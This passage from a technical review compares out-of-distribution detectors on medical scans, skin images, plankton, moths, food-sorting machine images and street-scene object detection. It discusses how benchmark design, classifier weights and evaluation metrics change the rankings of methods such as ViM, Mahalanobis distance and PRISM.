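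ViM's results on the brain scans are open to the same doubt. Gutbrod and colleagues withheld one scanner model from training and tested whether detectors flagged its images, which show the same two diagnoses as the training scans. ViM's AUROC was 97.6% on these images, compared with 98.2% on scans of stroke patients and 97.0% on scans of people with brain tumours. Its high scores on stroke and tumours could therefore come from differences in equipment and image preparation. The benchmark has no set of brain scans in which only the disease is new, so it can't rule this out.

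A different definition of near-OOD would better match the hospital's problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) holds out some of a dataset's classes and treats them as near-OOD. For datasets with two classes, this means training on healthy images and testing on diseased ones. Images from other datasets count as far-OOD. Ahmed and Courville recommended this approach for natural images, and it keeps most differences in equipment out of the near-OOD score.

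### Evidence from skin images and radiology

Studies in dermatology also find that classifiers do badly on diagnoses absent from their training data. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia et al., 2022) analysed a 2019 international contest that included images of such diagnoses. The 25 best algorithms labelled 47.1% of these images as malignant, which in a clinic would lead to many unnecessary biopsies.

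esanum's *Skin cancer detection apps disappoint in rare lesion recognition* describes a test of two models on rare skin cancers. One model rated 5 of 28 Merkel cell carcinomas as low-risk. It also rated 62.2% of examples of two common harmless growths as high-risk, so it may have caught the other carcinomas partly because it rated most growths as high-risk. The other model did not list Merkel cell carcinoma among its five most likely diagnoses for any of the 28 images, perhaps because it had never learned that class.

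Unlike those two studies, *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* (2026) tested a separate detector, the energy score, with a classifier that sorts skin lesions into four classes. The detector separated diagnoses outside those classes with an AUROC of only 59.9%. The classifier's F1 score also fell from 74.3% on images like its training data to 54.9% on smartphone photographs from another collection. That collection had a different mix of diagnoses, so the camera may not be the only cause of the drop.

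*Optimizing skin disease diagnosis* (2024) notes that pictures people send in online often show diseases missing from the training data. The study used mpox as an example of a disease that appeared after its main training data had been collected. It trained on 50 mpox images and tested on 170, so it measured how well a system adapts once a few cases are available, which is easier than catching the first case.

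Gutbrod and colleagues describe an earlier radiology contest that used MRI and CT scans, with artificial damage and unfamiliar conditions as the anomalies. Results varied greatly between types of anomaly, and no method was reliable enough for immediate clinical use. Like the skin studies, the contest used previously collected images. A study of a detector in a working clinic could also measure how often new conditions appear and how staff respond to its alarms.

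### Why the ranking changes

Gutbrod and colleagues suggest two reasons why feature-based detectors do better on medical images. Medical images vary less than natural ones, and medical classifiers usually have few classes. Both could give the known images a more compact set of features, which would make outliers easier to spot.

The small number of classes clearly matters for the brain scans. With only two logits, f₁ and f₂,

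MSP = 1 / (1 + exp(−|f₁ − f₂|)).

The score depends only on the difference between the network's logits for the two diagnoses. A heart scan can produce a large difference just as easily as a brain scan. Any other score that rises with this difference must rank the images in the same order. As expected, three detectors that use only the probabilities have identical AUROCs on every brain-scan test. Maximum logit and energy also use the overall level of the logits, but this didn't help them on the near-OOD sets.

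Having few classes can't be the whole explanation, though. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes. ViM and nearest neighbour beat MSP on it in OpenOOD, but MSP still has a near-OOD AUROC of 88.0%. The cell classifier has three classes, and most feature-based detectors are only a little better than MSP on its near-OOD images.

The evidence for low variance is weaker. The average standard deviation of pixel intensity is 0.148 for the cell images and 0.149 for the surgical ones, against 0.226 for ImageNet. But the software rescales each colour channel before the image enters the network, which removes much of this difference in contrast. Medical images may still vary less in content, but pixel intensity doesn't measure that well. Training a classifier on a narrow range of natural photographs, such as a few kinds of bird, would test the idea better.

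Weak classifiers could explain why logit-based methods do badly, since a network that often misclassifies known images gives them low confidence, but they don't explain why feature-based methods do well. ViM and Mahalanobis distance get their best results with the brain classifier, which has the lowest F1 score of the three.

The ImageNet side of the comparison also depends on the classifier. Gutbrod and colleagues report results for OpenOOD's usual ResNet-50. Krumpl and colleagues used a ResNet-50 with the same design and the same known classes but different published weights. These are the AUROCs on OpenOOD's ImageNet sets:

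| Detector | Near, usual weights | Near, other weights | Far, usual weights | Far, other weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0% | 72.5% | 85.2% | 81.5% |
| Maximum logit | 76.5% | 69.2% | 89.6% | 76.5% |
| SCALE | 81.4% | 68.0% | 96.5% | 75.8% |
| ViM | 72.1% | 65.0% | 92.7% | 92.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 55.4% | 76.5% | 74.3% | 93.7% |

With the usual weights, SCALE is the best of the five methods on both groups and Mahalanobis distance is the worst, but with the other weights Mahalanobis distance is the best on both. Differences in settings between the two studies may account for some of the change, and ViM shows that feature-based methods don't always gain, but much of the supposed contrast between natural and medical images disappears with a different set of weights. A hospital would have chosen SCALE from the first ranking and Mahalanobis distance from the second. Mahalanobis distance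 beat SCALE by 38 points on the surgical near-OOD sets and by 12 on the brain scans.

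## Plankton surveys, industrial sorting and street scenes

Many of OpenMIBOOD's tests change the equipment along with the disease, so a detector may score well without recognising the disease. Plankton surveys and food-sorting machines allow a cleaner test because the same camera records both familiar and unfamiliar objects. New classes also appear there in ordinary use, as they do on roads, where a car may encounter an animal or a piece of debris that was not in its training data.

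Researchers have built benchmarks for plankton surveys, industrial sorting and street scenes, but none of the studies below tested a deployed detector. The industrial study comes closest because it used images from a prototype sorting machine.

### Plankton and bubbles

In Daya Bay, near Shenzhen in China, blooms of jellyfish or of a small swimming snail can clog the cooling system of a nuclear power plant. An automatic survey has to find these animals among rarer plankton, bubbles and debris. Han, He and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, built a test from a public collection of images from the bay. They split its 92 categories into three groups and added a fourth from other datasets:

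| Group | Contents |
|---|---|
| Known | 54 kinds of plankton that matter for monitoring |
| Near-OOD | 26 rarer or less important kinds, including larvae |
| Far-OOD, bubbles and particles | 12 categories such as bubbles, fish eggs and body fragments |
| Far-OOD, generic | Seven standard sets, including CIFAR, house numbers and textures |

The near-OOD plankton are new only to the classifier, since experts had already named and labelled them. But they come from the same collection as the known plankton, so a detector can't rely on obvious differences between datasets.

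Han and colleagues ran 22 detectors on nine network designs. The table gives FPR@95. "Residual" is ViM without the energy score.

| Detector | Near plankton | Bubbles and particles | Generic sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 35.3% | 37.3% | 47.4% |
| Energy | 23.6% | 57.4% | 36.5% |
| ASH | 38.2% | 40.6% | 73.2% |
| Residual | 56.9% | 27.7% | 0.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 44.6% | 21.4% | 0.0% |
| ViM | 23.1% | 13.8% | 0.0% |

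Energy does well on unfamiliar plankton and badly on bubbles, while Residual and Mahalanobis distance do the opposite. ViM uses both energy and the residual, which may be why it does well throughout, but it trails MSP on ImageNet's near-OOD sets. ASH, which led the ImageNet comparison in OpenOOD version 1.5, is worse than MSP on all three plankton tests.

Part of the contrast between energy's near and far results may come from the choice of network. Han and colleagues report each detector on whichever network gave it the highest AUROC on the test images, and for far-OOD they averaged the bubbles with the generic sets. Energy was therefore tested with a vision transformer on the far sets and a DenseNet on the near one. Residual and Mahalanobis distance used the same DenseNet design for both, so the evidence that they are weak on near plankton is stronger. Choosing networks on the test images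 also inflates every figure somewhat.

The generic sets alone would have been a poor guide. Residual and Mahalanobis distance reject nearly every image of a house number or landscape, which a plankton camera would not encounter, but both do worse than MSP on unfamiliar plankton.

Sixteen of the 22 detectors had a lower AUROC on bubbles and particles than on near plankton, so the bubbles were not an easy test either. Some of these errors may be forgivable, because a body fragment can come from a known animal.

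Han and colleagues also report FPR@95 under both conventions, and the choice determines whether OpenMax, which adds an "unknown" class to the classifier's output, looks far worse than the MSP baseline or slightly better. At the threshold that keeps 95% of known plankton, OpenMax accepts 89.0% of near plankton, against 35.3% for MSP. At the threshold that catches 95% of the novel plankton, it flags 17.3% of known plankton, against 18.9% for MSP.

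They consider the first convention more suitable for plankton because valuable images are rare and most of what the camera records is noise. Suppose 10,000 images contain 1,000 known plankton and 9,000 bubbles and particles. With ViM and a 95% threshold, the survey keeps 950 plankton images and about 1,240 images of bubbles and particles. More than half of the images it keeps are therefore noise, compared with 78% for MSP. A 99% threshold would keep another 40 plankton images, but ViM would then accept 45.6% of the bubbles and particles.

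### Unseen insects and camera-trap animals

Insect surveys more plausibly encounter new classes, since many insect species have not been scientifically described. Open-Insect, a benchmark for recognising moths, groups its novel images by geography and, according to *TerraIncognita* (2025), includes a test set of species that are probably undescribed.

In *CUBE*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used its Central American part. They tested on unknown species from the same region, species from elsewhere, and insects other than moths. Another set came from Barro Colorado Island in Panama.

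Their method, CUBE, trains on pictures of additional species that are neither known classes nor part of the test. A conventional approach would put all of these into one "unknown" class. CUBE instead gives each known species c its own rejection score e_c beside the usual logit f_c, and computes the probability that an image belongs to a lookalike:

π_c = exp(e_c) / (exp(f_c) + exp(e_c)).

An additional species raises the rejection scores of only the known species it resembles most. The detector also compares a test image with stored averages of the additional species and uses a model that matches images to scientific names. CUBE-E, a variant, also uses where the photograph was taken.

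The table gives AUROC for the first three columns and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) for the island set. "Extended" is an earlier method that also trains on additional species.

| Method | Local species | Species from elsewhere | Other insects | Island set, AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NECO | 79.5% | 78.9% | 95.5% | 3.6% |
| Mahalanobis, length-normalised | 88.0% | 88.7% | 97.4% | 5.9% |
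| fDBD | 92.7% | 94.3% | 96.2% | 19.0% |
| Extended | 95.0% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 34.4% |
| CUBE | 95.8% | 98.7% | 99.1% | 38.8% |
| CUBE-E | 96.0% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 36.0% |

NECO and the length-normalised Mahalanobis score, the best detectors for EVA02-L on ImageNet-OOD and NINCO, do much worse on local moths than the methods that train on additional species. They come close to the other methods only on insects that aren't moths. A test of only these easy cases would not have revealed the 13-point gap between NECO and fDBD, a detector that measures an image's distance from the boundaries between classes.

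Most of CUBE's gain comes from training on pictures of additional species. When trained only on known species, Tan and colleagues' system had an AUROC of 92.9% on local species, about the same as fDBD. A simple form of training on the additional species raised it to 94.9%, and all the other components together added less than one percentage point. As with outlier exposure, the benefit may depend on how much the additional species resemble the ones that turn up later.

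Location helps most when the test species live in another region, because the coordinates alone then provide much of the answer. On the island set, adding location lowered AUROC from 96.1% to 95.7%.

The island results also show that a high AUROC can mean little when new species are rare. CUBE has an AUROC of 96.1% but an AUPR of only 38.8%, so averaged across recall levels, about three in five flagged images would be false alarms. Novel images probably make up no more than about 2% of this test, since one detector with an AUROC of 78.0% had an AUPR of 2.2%, and random guessing would give an AUPR roughly equal to the share of novel images. FPR@95 doesn't reflect this difficulty either. The length-normalised Mahalanobis score slightly beats Extended on that metric (22.0% against 22.8%), although its AUPR is about a sixth as high.

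Camera traps for mammals have fewer comparable tests. *Improving Wildlife Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reviews several camera-trap classifiers and concludes that none can detect animals outside its training data. One of them, SpeciesNet, has about 2,000 classes and more than 60 million training images. Even a test labelled OOD may not contain new species. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) evaluates a British wildlife model on 20,212 images labelled OOD from a separate archive, but deliberately keeps only 14 species that the model already knows. This is a useful test of how well the model copes with other people's cameras, but it doesn't measure whether the model can detect new species.

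### Foreign objects in food

A machine that sorts almonds has to remove shells, stones and glass without throwing away good almonds. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) contains 3.1 million images of 444 kinds of object, photographed as they fell through a prototype of such a machine. Of these kinds, 387 are food, including 12 varieties of wheat, and 57 are other things, such as glass and cigarette butts.

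They defined four classification tasks, with 7 classes of almond products, 12 of wheat, 29 of seeds and kernels, and 324 of undamaged food. Each task has four levels of novelty:

- near-OOD: foods outside the task's classes
- far-OOD: non-food objects photographed in the same machine
- extreme-OOD: photographs from ImageNet, iNaturalist, Places365 and Textures
- synthetic: 25 kinds of artificial image, such as noise and plain black frames

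The collection avoids two faults of the older ImageNet tests. To prevent contamination, the team ran one class at a time and cleaned the machine in between. A later check of 63,936 images found only 25 with an unexpected object. To test whether the background revealed the class, the team also trained a network on almond images with the object covered up, and the network learned nothing useful. That test compared known classes with one another, but the near and far sets came from the same machine, so a difference in background is unlikely to help a detector there either.

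Krumpl and colleagues tested 22 detectors on a ResNet-18 and a small transformer. The table averages the results over both networks and all four tasks. The first four columns show FPR@95, and the last shows the average AUROC over the four levels.

| Detector | Near | Far | Extreme | Synthetic | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gram matrices | 35.7% | 19.8% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 95.5% |
| ViM | 45.4% | 32.4% | 15.9% | 14.1% | 93.1% |
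| Nearest neighbour | 43.8% | 33.6% | 18.9% | 20.3% | 91.8% |
| ReAct | 60.5% | 47.7% | 49.0% | 49.5% | 82.9% |
| SCALE | 60.9% | 46.6% | 52.7% | 53.0% | 79.4% |
| ASH-S | 62.5% | 49.6% | 55.7% | 56.9% | 78.3% |
| MSP | 68.8% | 60.7% | 57.2% | 62.4% | 81.1% |

Sastry and Oore's Gram-matrix detector leads at every level. Its lead on the old LSUN test depended on crude resizing, but the near and far images here have no such artefact. ReAct, SCALE and ASH-S, which are among the leaders on ImageNet, rank only 10th, 13th and 17th of the 22 by average FPR@95.

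Of the 21 other established methods, 18 beat the MSP baseline on average FPR@95, but only 11 beat it on average AUROC, and SCALE and ASH-S are not among those 11. The validation images may help the tunable methods a little, because they show six non-food classes from the same machine, and a real operator might not have such images.

Food sorting also needs a stricter threshold than the usual 95%, because discarding 5% of good food is normally unacceptable. Suppose a million good items and 1,000 foreign objects pass through the machine. At the Gram-matrix detector's average rates, the 95% threshold discards 50,000 good items and lets about 200 foreign objects through. A 99% threshold discards 10,000 good items but lets about 370 foreign objects through. With MSP, the 99% threshold would let 825 through.

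Some of the remaining errors are understandable, such as the Gram-matrix detector accepting 79.4% of blanched peanuts on the almond task. But it also accepted 90.6% of wood pellets and 57.6% of cigarette butts, which no person would mistake for almonds.

### Does the number of classes decide the ranking?

Medical classifiers have few classes, which is one possible reason why feature-based detectors do well on them. The four food tasks allow a better test of this idea, because the camera stays the same while the number of classes rises from 7 to 324. Krumpl and colleagues report AUROC for each task in their PRISM study, using a ResNet-18:

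| Detector | Almonds (7) | Wheat (12) | Kernels (29) | All food (324) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 75.0% | 39.9% | 86.7% | 90.6% |
| SCALE | 66.1% | 56.7% | 84.6% | 94.7% |
| ViM | 97.4% | 98.3% | 97.9% | 84.7% |
| Gram matrices | 97.8% | 98.7% | 97.8% | 95.9% |

ViM beats MSP by 22 points on almonds but trails it by six when the classifier is trained to recognize 324 foods. SCALE's margin over MSP changes in the opposite direction. Besides the number of classes, the tasks differ in their near-OOD foods and in how similar the classes look, with wheat varieties much more alike than foods in general. Still, the results suggest that the label set matters as well as the type of image.

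The ICONIC-444 paper offers another explanation for why feature-based detectors lead, which is that industrial images produce features more clearly separated by class than ImageNet photographs do. The ratio of the distance between classes to the scatter within them was 3.67 on ICONIC-444 and 1.31 on ImageNet. However, the ICONIC-444 figure comes from the 324-class task, where ViM loses to MSP, so class separation alone can't explain the lead.

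They have more direct evidence about ReAct. ReAct caps large feature values, which works on ImageNet because novel images tend to produce a few very large ones. In the food images, known and novel objects have similar feature values, so there is little to cap.

Large pretrained models don't remove the problem. CLIP correctly identified 20.3% of almond products from their names and 34.7% from better descriptions, compared with 95.5% for the ResNet-18. A CLIP-based method that also learned from 16 known images still accepted 89.9% of near-OOD objects as known. None of the three CLIP methods that Krumpl and colleagues tried used names for novel objects, but adding such names is unlikely to help a model that can't reliably recognise the known objects.

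Pretraining can still improve the features. For one small ConvNeXt on the almond task, starting from ImageNet weights cut ViM's near-OOD FPR@95 from 84.1% to 30.7%, even though ImageNet has no images like this machine's. The Gram-matrix detector did not improve (35.0% without pretraining, 36.7% with it).

### One set of settings for three domains

A user who has no novel examples needs a detector that works without tuning. In September 2026, Krumpl and colleagues tested PRISM this way, using the same settings on natural, medical and industrial images, though each domain had its own trained classifiers. PRISM always keeps 512 feature directions and uses layers set by a fixed rule for each type of network. The rival methods use each benchmark's own tuning procedure, which gives some of them an advantage over PRISM.

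| Detector | Natural | Medical | Industrial | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 81.5% | 57.8% | 73.1% | 70.8% |
| SCALE | 77.7% | 66.5% | 75.5% | 73.3% |
| Gram matrices | 87.5% | 75.1% | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Mahalanobis, length-normalised | 87.2% | 84.1% | 96.1% | 89.1% |
| PRISM | 90.4% | 94.9% | 96.6% | 93.9% |

PRISM has the best average AUROC, by almost five points, and the fixed settings seem to be a strength. Using 128, 256 or 768 directions instead of 512 changes that average by less than half a point, so even if the team had picked 512 after seeing the results, that could not explain the lead.

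About three quarters of that lead comes from the medical images, where a detector can score well by responding to a new scanner or stain. On ImageNet, PRISM and the length-normalised Mahalanobis score are nearly tied, at 90.0% and 89.9%. On the industrial images, the Gram-matrix detector beats PRISM by one point with a ResNet-18 but trails it by six with the small transformer. PRISM scores 90.1% on the 324-class food task, below MSP.

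PRISM's score combines two parts, and which one works better depends on the domain. The distance within the main feature directions works better on ImageNet and the food images. On medical images, the part of the features outside those directions reaches 95.7% alone, compared with 94.9% for the full score. The full score still has the best average across the three domains. All these averages again include easy images such as textures.

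### Why boxes make the problem harder

A classifier for plankton or almonds gets one object at a time, but a car's camera system has to find the objects first. Its object-detection network proposes boxes, gives each a class and a confidence score, and discards those below a confidence threshold. A novelty detector then scores only the remaining boxes, so it cannot flag a deer if the network draws no box around it.

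The usual benchmark, from a 2022 paper that introduced a training method called VOS, doesn't count such misses. It runs the detector on a set of images that should contain no known objects. Every box the detector draws on those images counts as an error to flag, and every box it draws on the ordinary test images counts as correct. AUROC then measures how well the detector separates the two groups of boxes.

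Suppose 100 photographs each show one deer. The network misses every deer but draws ten boxes around shadows and labels them "car". A detector that scores all ten lower than any box on the ordinary images gets an AUROC of 100%, although the system has found no deer.

Such misses are common. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) examined two versions of Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector. One was trained on 20 everyday classes from the Pascal VOC dataset, and the other on street objects from BDD100k, a collection of driving scenes. The street version drew no boxes on 59% of the novel images from Open Images and 45% of those from COCO, two large collections of everyday photographs, and those images had no effect on the published scores.

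Like the ImageNet sets, the novel sets contained known objects. Montoya and colleagues found people or parts of people in 106 images and dining tables in 142. A correct box around a person in these images had counted as an error.

### Counting the objects that a system misses

They removed the contaminated images and sorted the rest by similarity to the training classes. For the Pascal VOC network, a zebra counts as near because it resembles a horse, while objects that don't closely resemble any training class count as far. The novel images for the street network form a third group, "farther", because they resemble its training images least. The finished benchmark has 7,767 images.

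They also added metrics that use the labelled positions of the unknown objects. A box counts as locating an object if the area they share is at least half of the total area they cover. Let U be the number of labelled unknown objects, F the number that the system locates and flags as novel, and M the number that it locates but mistakes for a known class. Then

recall = F/U,

open-set error = M/U,

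and the remaining U − F − M objects are ignored. Precision is the share of flagged boxes that locate a labelled unknown object. The benchmark also reports average precision, which summarises precision over different levels of recall.

The table shows results for Faster R-CNN on the COCO images, using the detector with the highest AUROC for each group of objects. This was GEN, which uses the class probabilities, for near and far objects, and LaRD, which uses an intermediate layer, for farther objects.

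| Unknown objects | AUROC | Found | Mistaken for known | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 87.4% | 26.1% | 14.3% | 59.6% |
| Far | 84.5% | 11.0% | 8.7% | 80.3% |
| Farther | 96.6% | 4.2% | 0.7% | 95.1% |

The system with the highest AUROC misses almost all unknown objects. Only 21% of the boxes it flags cover a labelled unknown object, compared with 74% for near objects. The detector scores well on the old metric because that metric measures how well it recognises the network's stray boxes.

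Averaged over networks and methods, the systems found about 14% of near objects, those most like the known classes, and 3% to 9% of farther ones, depending on the type of detector. Unfamiliar objects tend to be easier to overlook here the less they resemble the known classes, because training teaches the network to treat everything outside those classes as background. In image classification, less resemblance usually makes them easier to flag. A zebra looks enough like a horse for the network to draw a box around it, but the resemblance also makes the network more likely to label it a horse.

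The pattern doesn't hold for every network. With Mahalanobis distance on RT-DETR, a newer transformer-based design, recall on the COCO images was 22.8% for near objects, 6.6% for far ones and 25.0% for farther ones. The farther group also uses a different training set from the other two, so its results don't isolate the effect of distance.

No novelty detector performs best in every setting. GEN is among the best on Faster R-CNN with Pascal VOC but detects none of the near objects on RT-DETR. Mahalanobis distance does well on RT-DETR but detects almost nothing on Faster R-CNN with Pascal VOC. ASH does not repeat its success on ImageNet, and its AUROC is only 49% on the street version of Faster R-CNN.

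The new metrics also have a weakness, because they depend on complete labels. If the system correctly flags an object that nobody labelled, its precision falls. AUROC avoids this problem and correlates moderately with recall across the study, so Montoya and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of metric. A lower confidence threshold would keep more boxes and could raise recall, but it would also produce more false alarms.

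Even the improved test provides little evidence about detecting unknown objects on a road. The street network was trained on driving scenes, but the novel objects in its test appear in everyday photographs from COCO and Open Images. The change of scene alone could make the network miss objects or help a detector recognise the network's stray boxes. Measuring the risk for a car would require driving footage in which people have labelled the unfamiliar animals and debris, including any that the network misses.
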